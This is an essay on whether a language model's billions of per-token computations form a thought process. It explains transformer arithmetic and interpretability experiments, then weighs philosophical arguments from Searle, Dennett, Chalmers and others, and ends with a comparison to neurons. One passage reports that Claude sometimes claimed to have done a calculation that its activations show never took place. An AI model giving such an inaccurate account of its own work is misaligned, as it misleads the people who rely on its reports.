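# Do the Billions of Computations Behind Each Token of a Language Model Form a Thought Process?

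## What does a language model compute to produce one token?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a passage, calculates a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. Nearly all of the calculation is multiplication and addition. Training on large amounts of text sets the numbers used in these operations, called parameters or weights. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote of "billions of computations" for every word a model produces.

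Some people think a language model works out an answer in stages, somewhat as a person does, while others think it runs a huge number of separate calculations whose combined result reads as sensible text. To choose between these views, we first need to know what the calculations are.

### From a prompt to a token

Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has made public, has 201,088 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). We assume here that each of the prompt's eight words is one token.

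For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers (2,880 in gpt-oss-120b). The eight vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position and that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Its value at any point is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. At the start, the vector at "Dallas" holds little more than the identity of the token. By the last layer, the vector at a position has changed so that a single matrix multiplication converts it into the prediction of the next token (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, July 2026).

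Between these two points, the model applies its layers in order (gpt-oss-120b has 36). One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

Attention is where positions exchange information. The block consists of heads that work in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices and so obtains three short vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "is", the head multiplies that position's query with the key of every position up to and including "is", entry by entry, and sums the products for each key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights. The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream at "is". If $x_j$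 is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's contribution at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices for values and output. When the weight on "Dallas" is large, the head copies some of what the residual stream holds at "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. Elhage and colleagues stressed that two things are separable here: the queries and keys determine which position a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves.

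The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries researchers call neurons, and passes each entry through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 2,880 numbers, which it adds to the stream. The nonlinear function takes little compute but is necessary, because a chain of matrix multiplications with nothing in between is equivalent to a single one.

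In gpt-oss-120b this block has a further twist. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of one large one. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the general form. A small component called the router computes a score for each expert from the residual stream $h$, only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the block returns a weighted sum of their outputs:

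$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is its weight. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks 4 of 128 experts separately for each token in each layer, so the experts that process "Dallas" may be quite different from those that process "capital".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each of the 201,088 tokens. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A short procedure outside the network then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model answers correctly, the token is "Austin".

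The model appends "Austin" and runs again, for the new position only. No position reads from later ones, so the keys and values of the first eight positions stay the same, and the software reuses the copies stored in the key-value cache. To save memory, gpt-oss-120b has only 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers each per layer, so across 36 layers the cache holds 2 × 8 × 64 × 36 = 36,864 numbers per token. Later positions therefore receive information from these keys and values as well as from the chosen word, but experiments have to determine how much of a line of reasoning passes this way.

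### Counting the operations

When a model multiplies a vector by a matrix, each weight in the matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a matrix with *n* weights takes about 2*n* operations per token. Adding these up over all matrices gives a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, derives this rule step by step, and the research group EleutherAI uses the same figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each weight.

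Attention also requires computation that uses no weights. For each earlier position, a head multiplies a query with a stored key and then adds in a stored value. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 64 heads that handle 64 numbers each, or 4,096 in total. Each number takes two operations for the key and two for the value, so a layer performs 16,384 operations for every token of context it attends to. Half of the layers attend to the whole context, up to 131,072 tokens, and the other half attend to only the most recent 128.

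A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so only those count towards the total computation for that token. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.13 billion, or about 4.4%, are active for any one token.

| Part of the computation | Active parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices of the attention blocks | 0.96 billion | 1.9 billion |
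| Four experts in each of 36 layers | 3.59 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Scores for the vocabulary | 0.58 billion | 1.2 billion |
| **All weights** | **5.13 billion** | **10.3 billion** |
| Reading a context of 1,000 tokens | none | 0.3 billion |
| Reading a context of 131,072 tokens | none | 38.7 billion |

On the eight-token prompt, reading the context adds under five million operations, compared with about ten billion for the weights. Reading the context takes more operations than the weights once the context exceeds around 35,000 tokens. For a conventional model without experts, How To Scale Your Model puts this point at eight times the width of the residual stream, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. Producing the word "Austin" takes about 74 billion operations, more than the rule gives, because the model has to process all eight tokens of the prompt before it can produce the first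 token of the answer. Each token after that takes about ten billion.

Newer models are larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, so its weights account for about 98 billion operations per token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The simple formula for attention doesn't work for this model, because the model compresses the keys and values of several tokens into one entry before reading them. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, the model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor. A later model in the series uses 8 billion active parameters per token while it reads a prompt and 16 billion while it writes (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

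These totals measure amounts of computation, which are a poor guide to importance. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), which counts operations in much the same way, leaves out normalisation, softmax, the nonlinear functions and the selection of experts because they take so little computation. Yet a model without nonlinear functions would lose most of its abilities. The router in gpt-oss-120b has under half a percent of the active weights in its block, but it determines which experts run. Most of the ten billion operations happen in parallel within a layer, so they don't amount to ten billion successive steps.

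### Features, attention heads and circuits

Examining a language model's operations one at a time doesn't show what each contributes to the answer, because different multiplications can produce the same result. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and a later layer multiplied them by the weights 2 and 1, then added the products, 6 and 4, to get 10. If we rotate both the vector and the weights by the same angle, the vector can become (5, 0) and the weights (2, −1). The products are now 10 and 0, but their sum is still 10, so every later stage receives exactly what it received before.

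Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the same holds for a whole transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use. Leaving aside the normalisation steps, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave identically with different numbers inside. The meaning of the number in slot 1,407 of the stream, if it has one, therefore depends partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce. The list of operations is also a matter of convenience. A programmer could merge an attention head's value and output matrices into one, which would be mathematically equivalent but, as they note, horribly inefficient.

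A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, so many pieces of information have to share the same dimensions.

Researchers therefore work with larger units. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that it computes during a run, as opposed to its fixed weights) that stands for something. The working assumption is that the activation vector $h$ at a given position is roughly a sum of a few features drawn from a very large stock,

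$$h \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$$

with the strength $a_i$ at zero for almost all of them. Unlike the number in one slot, a direction survives rotation, because it turns along with everything else. Some features are humble, such as the part of speech of the current word or the length of a line in characters. Others stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, or for the fact that the model is undergoing a test.

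An attention head is a unit built into the model's architecture. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add up, so it makes sense to study them one by one. In models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks, the researchers could translate a head's weights into a table of which next tokens become more likely given an earlier token and the current one. No such complete table exists for a large model.

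A circuit is a set of features or heads and the connections through which they affect each other and the output. Anthropic found one in Claude that is active by default and makes the model say it has too little information to answer. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for familiar entities suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When the name is unknown, the circuit normally stays active and the model declines. These few sentences describe a mechanism that would be very hard to find in a list of ten billion multiplications.

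Such descriptions are incomplete. Anthropic reports that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it found may be artefacts of the tools. It also reports that a researcher needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Interventions

A feature for Texas in the activations could have no effect on the answer, so finding one does not establish that the model uses it. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers proceed as usual and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run.

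An ablation removes a piece of content from the model's computation. When Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Anthropic found a feature for "rabbit" active before the second line began. When the researchers subtracted that feature, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. An ablation can mislead, however, because removing content may also damage the computation in ways unrelated to that content.

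In a swap, researchers replace the features for one concept with those for another. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". They then replaced those features with ones for California, without changing the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Merely disrupting the computation would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state, so this is good evidence that the model took the capital from whichever state the features represented.

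*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a version of this operation that measures how strongly an activation points in each of two directions, exchanges the two values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the strengths were 5 for Texas and 0 for California, they become 0 and 5.

### What exactly is in dispute

Anyone with the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the right hardware can record every operation the model performs between reading "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and producing "Austin". The record includes every cause of the answer inside the network. The remark that a model "only multiplies matrices" is true, but all sides accept it, so it doesn't settle whether the computation is a thought process.

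The dispute is over whether a second, much shorter description of the same run is also true, in which the model first arrived at Texas and then got from Texas to Austin. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), defines multi-step reasoning as drawing conclusions through intermediate steps, each of which builds on the previous one. It calls this reasoning implicit when it takes place wholly in the activations and explicit when the model writes the steps out. Under the rival description, the model used a shortcut. Training may have tied "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", with no intermediate step through Texas. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic and predict the same word, but they predict different results under a swap. Describing the run as reasoning is useful only if it gives the right predictions in cases like that.

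Whether the output reads coherently is a separate issue. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation. The text was orderly, but the calculation seems not to have taken place, because Anthropic found no sign of it in the activations. Conversely, in the swap experiment the model gave the wrong answer, "Sacramento", for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but reached it by the same steps as the right answer.

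Whether a model has experiences is also a separate question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which internal contents a model can report and reason with, and takes no position on whether subjective experience accompanies them. In the Texas example, the two-step description is true if a state representing Texas arose in the model and caused the answer because it represented Texas, whether or not the model experienced anything.

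## When would many small computations count as one thought process?

We use "thought process" to mean a sequence of states with content, in which earlier states cause later ones because of their content. If someone thinks of Texas and then of taxes only because the words sound alike, the transition doesn't meet this definition, since nothing about Texas led to the thought of taxes.

We usually explain people's conclusions by what they believe. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Inspector Clouseau. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both,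 and we normally assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he used. The dispute over Texas and Austin is also about which route a system took to an answer it could have reached in more than one way.

### Five criteria

The definition contains three criteria: content, causal order, and transitions that respect content. Calling the result *one* process adds two more, integration and continuity.

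A state has content if it stands for something. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two conditions philosophers use to determine what a state stands for. The first is information, meaning that the state correlates with the thing under relevant conditions. The second is use, meaning that the state drives further processing and behaviour directed at the thing. He notes that few expect either condition to be enough alone. A network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello meets both. A simple classifier could detect from the network's activations whether a black tile lay on the square e4, and when the researchers altered the activations to stand for a white tile there, the network's moves suited a white tile better. A stone on a windowsill meets only the information condition, because its temperature carries information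 about sunshine but nothing uses the temperature to stand for sunshine.

Causal order requires earlier states to produce later ones, not just precede them. Someone adding 37 and 48 on paper gets 15 from the units, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. If she forgets the 1, her answer is 75. A film of the addition shows the same stages in order, but painting over the carried 1 in an early frame changes nothing in the later frames.

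Transitions respect content when what a state stands for explains what comes next. Suppose a student is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If she works out that Dallas is in Texas and then looks up the capital of Texas, she meets this condition, because she would have arrived at Sacramento if her first step had given California. A lookup table that lists every question with its answer does not meet it, because no state between question and answer stands for Texas. The rows for Dallas and Houston both give "Austin", but nothing connects them, so a misprint in one leaves the other unchanged. A machine that reads the table only matches strings, though whoever compiled it may have reasoned.

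Integration means that the process brings separate results to bear on a common conclusion. Clouseau passes, because neither the butler's story nor the closed hotel would have given him the lie without the other. Compare a weather simulation that divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. In a forecast for the next ten minutes, nothing that the program calculates for Lisbon affects what it calculates for Tokyo. The finished map looks coherent, but it consists of many regional calculations side by side. The simulation does fairly well on the other criteria, since its numbers stand for pressure and temperature and each state produces the next, so it is a useful warning that a coherent product can come from parts that never meet. (Whether the parts must meet in a single shared store, or only where a task needs them, is a further question.)

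Continuity requires that, over longer stretches of time, later stages build on earlier results instead of starting over. A mathematician meets this condition when she returns to a proof after lunch and continues from her third lemma. If a telephone helpline gives each of a caller's questions to a new employee who has no notes on the earlier ones, the process lacks continuity, even if the caller hears a sensible series of answers.

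All five conditions come in degrees, and a system can meet some without the others. None requires each small operation to have its own content. The addition on paper depends on a great many nerve cells, but we wouldn't expect each cell to represent the carried 1.

### Two arguments from the parts and their number

People who say that a language model is "only matrix multiplication" usually mean that nothing made of such operations could think. Leibniz made a similar argument in his *Monadology*. He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another", and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, not to machines.

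The difficulty with Leibniz's argument is the step from the parts to the whole. A visitor to an enlarged mechanical calculator would see gears, none of which adds 37 and 48, but the calculator does add them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also describes an enlarged brain, in which a visitor would see at best squirts of neurotransmitter. Anyone who accepts that brains think must therefore reject the inference. The argument is more persuasive if perception means conscious experience, because it's less obvious what would explain that. To explain a sequence of states that cause one another in virtue of their content, we know to look for an arrangement of parts.

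In John Searle's Chinese room argument (Searle 1980, *Minds, brains, and programs*), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to pass back symbols, and the people outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he took brains to be machines that do. But he argued that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that rules for handling symbols by their shape don't supply those powers.

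According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is, in Searle's words, "merely part of a whole system". The system also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the notes on intermediate results, and as a whole it may understand Chinese. Searle found this hard to take seriously. In a remark quoted in The New York Review of Books, he described it as the idea that the person does not understand, yet "somehow the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might. He also argued that if the man memorised the rules and symbols and did everything in his head, he would be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

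This answer avoids the fallacy of inferring from part to whole, but it assumes that whatever understands Chinese would have to be the man. Several philosophers deny that. John Haugeland said that the man only implements the program, so his ignorance doesn't matter. David Cole imagined asking the room how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would express a history and opinions that aren't Searle's, and Searle's beliefs would do nothing to produce them. Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such an understanding could exist apart from the only conscious person present. He may be right, but Searle's argument requires it to be impossible. The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program's steps without understanding what they achieve, but neither it nor the replies establish whether anything in the arrangement understands.

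Searle would accept reasoning only in a system with causal powers equal to those of the brain. If he is right, no discovery about a language model's circuits could show that it reasons, because even a perfect two-step route through Texas would be more symbol manipulation. His claim is about what content really is, whereas our criteria rely on the weaker notion of information and how it is used. A model could therefore meet them while Searle still denied that it understood anything.

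A system that performs ten billion operations for one token is not necessarily thinking. If someone replaced the weights of gpt-oss-120b with random numbers, it would perform just as many operations and produce gibberish. A graphics card drawing a racing game performs far more operations each second than the model does for a token. And Clouseau's inference takes only a few lines as a logical proof, so a very small program could get from the premises to the conclusion. Scale affects how much a system can store and how many things it can work out, but the number of operations doesn't determine their causal order or content.

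In a 1961 science-fiction story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations on numbers from a neighbour and passing on the results. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that machines only simulate thinking. Jack Copeland, writing about a similar case, argued that it doesn't follow that the whole lacks understanding just because no individual in it understands. We can't tell from the number of students or their ignorance whether the stadium went through anything like a train of thought. We would need to know what the numbers stood for and how the later ones depended on the earlier ones.

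### When is a description at a higher level true?

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which adds up prices. It can represent the prices as decimal digits and carry from column to column, or it can use binary numbers, and either procedure can run on gears or electronics.

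For the Dallas prompt, the computational level describes what the model does, which is to return the right capital. The implementation level describes the chips that multiply and add, so the remark about matrix multiplication belongs there too. Whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step is a question about the algorithm. Facts from the other two levels don't settle it, because different algorithms can give the same answers and run on the same chips.

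Marr's scheme identifies the level at which the dispute takes place but gives no test for whether a description at that level is true. Dennett (1991) offers one in *Real Patterns*. He starts from pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, that show black and white bars with some dots flipped at random. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to send the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a picture with nine wrong dots needs about ninety bits plus the short rule. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full dot-by-dot list. The description may contain some errors, and the pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it.

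Dennett then moves to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, although no individual cell moves. With enough gliders and other such objects, one could build a general-purpose computer. Dennett cites an estimate that it would need about 10¹³ cells, which would require a screen three kilometres across even if each cell were one millimetre wide. Such a computer could play chess. An observer who applied the rule to every cell could predict what happens next without error, but this would take an absurd amount of time. Another observer who saw it as a chess player could look for White's best move and usually make a correct prediction in seconds. Dennett thinks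 this second description would be true because it describes a pattern that supports reliable predictions, even though the rule for single cells explains every event.

The same comparison applies to cities and states. Suppose a system can answer ten questions, such as what the capital is or who the governor is, about the state containing each of 1,000 cities. A direct list of its answers needs 10,000 entries. A description in two steps, from city to state and from state to answer, needs 1,000 facts of the form "Dallas is in Texas" and 500 facts about the fifty states. The two-step description is far shorter, so by Dennett's test it describes a real pattern.

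But it is a pattern in the *answers*, and a lookup table with 10,000 rows would produce the same ones. Dennett accepts this kind of consequence. He thinks of beliefs as something like centres of gravity, which are useful and real enough without being objects inside the body, and he doesn't require a rule of thought to exist as a structure in the head. His opponent Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. The criteria of causal order and respect for content also require matching structures inside the system, but these don't have to be the sentence-like formulas Fodor proposed. We can still keep Dennett's test if we apply it to more data. For a language model, these include the activations and the results of interventions, which would distinguish the table from the two-step system.

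Dennett also argued that two interpretations of the same person could both predict well, disagree on important occasions, and leave no deeper fact to choose between them. Each interpreter would treat the other's successes as noise. In his discussion, a closer look at the details amounts to giving up the level of beliefs for a lower one. With a language model researchers can take that closer look, which should settle some disagreements, but it's possible that "the model went through Texas" and "the model used a shortcut" will each turn out to be right about part of a single run. (Some philosophers go further and suspect that one can map any system onto any algorithm, a worry that needs its own treatment.)

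### Can a network have separate beliefs?

So far we have assumed that a network could contain a state that stands for Texas and has effects of its own. Ramsey and colleagues argued that one kind of network could not contain such a state. They claimed that everyday psychology treats beliefs as discrete states with content, some of which play a part in a given inference while others don't. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

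To illustrate the alternative, they trained a small network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It learned all of them and also accepted "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on. The network has only 73 weights and biases, and each of them contributes to many sentences. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed throughout, and no identifiable part of the second network held the added sentence. They argued that in such a network it makes no sense to ask whether the stored belief about the hotel or the one about the train produced the conclusion. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily think of them, but they did not claim that it does.

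They considered several replies. One was that the network might store sentences separately in some way that isn't visible from the weights. They admitted that they couldn't rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on their critics. Another was to identify a belief with the pattern of activation across the four hidden units. They answered that people hold beliefs for years, even in their sleep, while a pattern of activation lasts only as long as the input. They also rejected identifying beliefs with *dispositions* to produce such patterns, because the same weights underlie all the dispositions and none can act without the others. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* questions whether beliefs would fail to exist just because a science has no place for them, since a science that has no place for middle-sized objects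 doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs.

For large networks, the critics can now show much of what they need to show. Researchers can change how the Othello network represents the colour of a single square, and in Claude they can replace the features for Texas with those for California while the rest of the question stays the same. These are discrete contents with separate effects, carried by directions in the activations rather than by single units. The objection that activations don't last also fails, because a step in an inference only has to last as long as the inference. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent ones, such as a judgement that someone is making now. In a network, dispositional attitudes would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations.

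Ramsey and colleagues have a better case about the weights. Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then recommended travelling to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a change to one belief. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", and Chalmers takes such results to suggest that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact. Ramsey and colleagues would recognise reasoning where discrete states with content are active in some inferences and idle in others. Their argument shows that a trained network need not contain such states, and their own small network may well contain none. But the argument doesn't rule out such states in every network, so one has to examine each network separately.

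### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards something that can be true or false. The long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move. An extended version, which he calls reason logging, would add a link wherever an earlier attitude plays a substantial role in forming a later one. A log with these links would be close to a record of a thought process in our sense.

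He insists on whole propositions because lists of active concepts leave too much out. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even the complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Current tools mostly find concepts, but Feng and colleagues went somewhat further. They trained one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries, and a third to match names with countries, so that they could read "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. The method works for a small invented world of prearranged facts. The swap of Texas for California falls short of his standard. It shows that the model used *which state it was*, but not that it represented the full proposition that Dallas is in Texas, although looking up a capital may not require that proposition.

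Chalmers argues that AI systems could have attitudes even if they have no minds, because one can define generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70. This definition lets researchers avoid the long dispute over whether AI systems have minds, but it sets a low bar for having content. If a thermostat meets that bar, then finding a representation in a language model is little evidence that the model reasons, and nearly all the evidence must come from how its representations are linked.

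Others object that the algorithm already explains everything the system does. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but he maintains that an explanation in terms of attitudes can also be true and useful. People can understand it, and it gives reasons and captures generalisations that are hard to see in the operations. That seems right, and it fits the chess player in the Game of Life. It is a reason to look for attitudes, but we can't use it to predict how many a log of a real model would contain.

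### Language models as Markov kernels

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks the word "reasoning" is a mistake. He collects definitions from dictionaries, psychology and computer science, which mostly come down to thinking about something logically and systematically in order to reach a conclusion. He then describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each possible context $x$ a probability distribution over the next token:

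$$\kappa_\theta : x \mapsto p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid x)$$

The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here, that state is the whole text in the context window. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the distributions match those in the training data. Højer argues that nothing in the architecture or the training objective enforces logic, so whatever looks like logic in the output reflects regularities in the data. He would call it *inference*, in the statistical sense of prediction from a sample.

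He suggests two measures of how closely a model approximates logic. Let $t$ be a change to the prompt that preserves its logic, such as a new name for a character in a puzzle. The model is approximately invariant if

$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $V$ is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. The second measure concerns a rule of logic that leads from $x$ to $y$. The model follows the rule to the extent that $\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$. Reasoning without flaws would have $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero. Højer cites several studies in which models changed their answers after irrelevant changes to a problem.

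He would accept that a system reasons if its design enforces logical relations, as in a program that proves theorems by fixed rules. This standard is coherent, but few people meet it. He cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational decision should not depend on irrelevant differences, but they also showed that people's decisions do depend on them. If a model's answers change with irrelevant differences, that is good evidence that it reasons unreliably or takes shortcuts in those cases. It doesn't show that the model never reasons, unless the same failures in people show that people never reason.

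The argument from training is weaker, because knowing what training selected for doesn't settle which mechanism it produced. A procedure that rewards only correct predictions can still produce a mechanism that works in steps, if working in steps is a good way to predict. Relatedly, Chalmers suggests that the best possible prediction of text may require generally true beliefs about the world.

Calling the model a kernel doesn't close that gap. Any system that reads a text of limited length and responds with certain probabilities is a kernel, including a person at a keyboard whom we could return to the same state before each question. In Marr's terms, the kernel belongs to the computational level. Højer acknowledges that a language model's kernel is implicit in its parameters, whereas a simple Markov model would list every transition in a table, and he asks whether this added complexity should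 change how we describe the operations. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a table for contexts of just eight tokens would need about 2.7 × 10⁴² rows, while the model has 116.8 billion parameters, so it must use the same machinery for a vast number of different contexts. The added complexity should at least lead us to check whether that machinery includes a general step from a state to its capital, many separate associations, or both. A table and a step-by-step reasoner could have the same kernel, with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Their responses would differ only if someone changed an intermediate state, and the kernel doesn't describe intermediate states.

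## How does the activity of cells add up to human thought, and how far does the comparison hold?

Human reasoning is the least disputed example of a thought process, and it too depends on enormous numbers of events that are not thoughts. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use round figures of 10¹¹ neurons (nerve cells) for the human brain and 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. That makes about a thousand synapses per neuron. Neither a complete list of these signals nor a list of a language model's matrix multiplications would include Texas or its capital. Neuroscientists can explain in great detail how individual neurons work, but only in outline how their combined activity produces thought.

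### Ion channels, spikes and single neurons

At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. The cell's membrane contains ion channels, pores that open to let charged atoms through. When signals from other neurons open some of these channels, the voltage shifts. If it rises past a threshold, sodium channels open, sodium rushes in and the voltage jumps. Potassium then flows out and brings the voltage back down, all within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels along a fibre to the cell's synapses, where it releases a chemical that opens channels in the next neuron and makes that neuron more or less likely to fire.

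A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so the information lies in their timing. Zheng and Meister estimate that each spike carries about two bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, fire a few times a second on average, while the cells that connect the eye to the brain can average 50 spikes a second under strong stimulation.

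Simple models treat a neuron as a unit that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum is large enough, much like a neuron in a language model's feed-forward block. Real neurons do more than this, and Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much more by training artificial networks to predict a neuron's output from its inputs. A network with one hidden unit was enough for a simple add-and-fire neuron. For a detailed computer simulation of a cell from the rat's cortex, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes accurately to the millisecond.

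Most of this complexity came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor. How much current it lets through depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses affect. Two signals that arrive close together on the same branch of the cell can therefore have a different effect from the same two signals on separate branches. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the cell combines signals that arrive at different moments. The researchers' own institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC), estimates that simulating one cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons (*In the Spotlight*).

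The network matched a simulated cell rather than a living one, and a smaller network of some other design might match it equally well. ELSC also leaves open how much of this capacity the brain uses. Still, the result makes it hard to equate a brain's neuron with a language model's. But it gives no reason to think that single cells have thoughts, since even the most complicated neuron only turns patterns of incoming spikes into outgoing ones.

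### Populations of neurons

Much of what the brain represents lies in the joint activity of many cells. In the areas that control movement, for example, a neuron responds to a broad range of directions, but most strongly to one preferred direction. One can estimate the direction of a movement by adding up the preferred directions $p_i$ of all the neurons, each in proportion to its firing rate $r_i$:

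$$d = \sum_i r_i\, p_i$$

If a cell that prefers "right" and a cell that prefers "up" both fire 30 times a second, the sum points diagonally up and to the right. If the second cell slows to 10, the sum turns towards the right. Together, the two cells represent a direction that neither represents alone. Zheng and Meister mention a brain implant for paralysed patients that works on the same general principle. It decodes the letters a person intends to write from the spikes of many neurons, at about 90 characters a minute.

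This resembles the way a language model represents a feature as a direction across many activations, though it is not yet clear how closely. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, hint at overlapping patterns like those in models. But they think evolution probably also produced cell types dedicated to sharing information over long distances, whereas in a model the same activations carry every kind of content.

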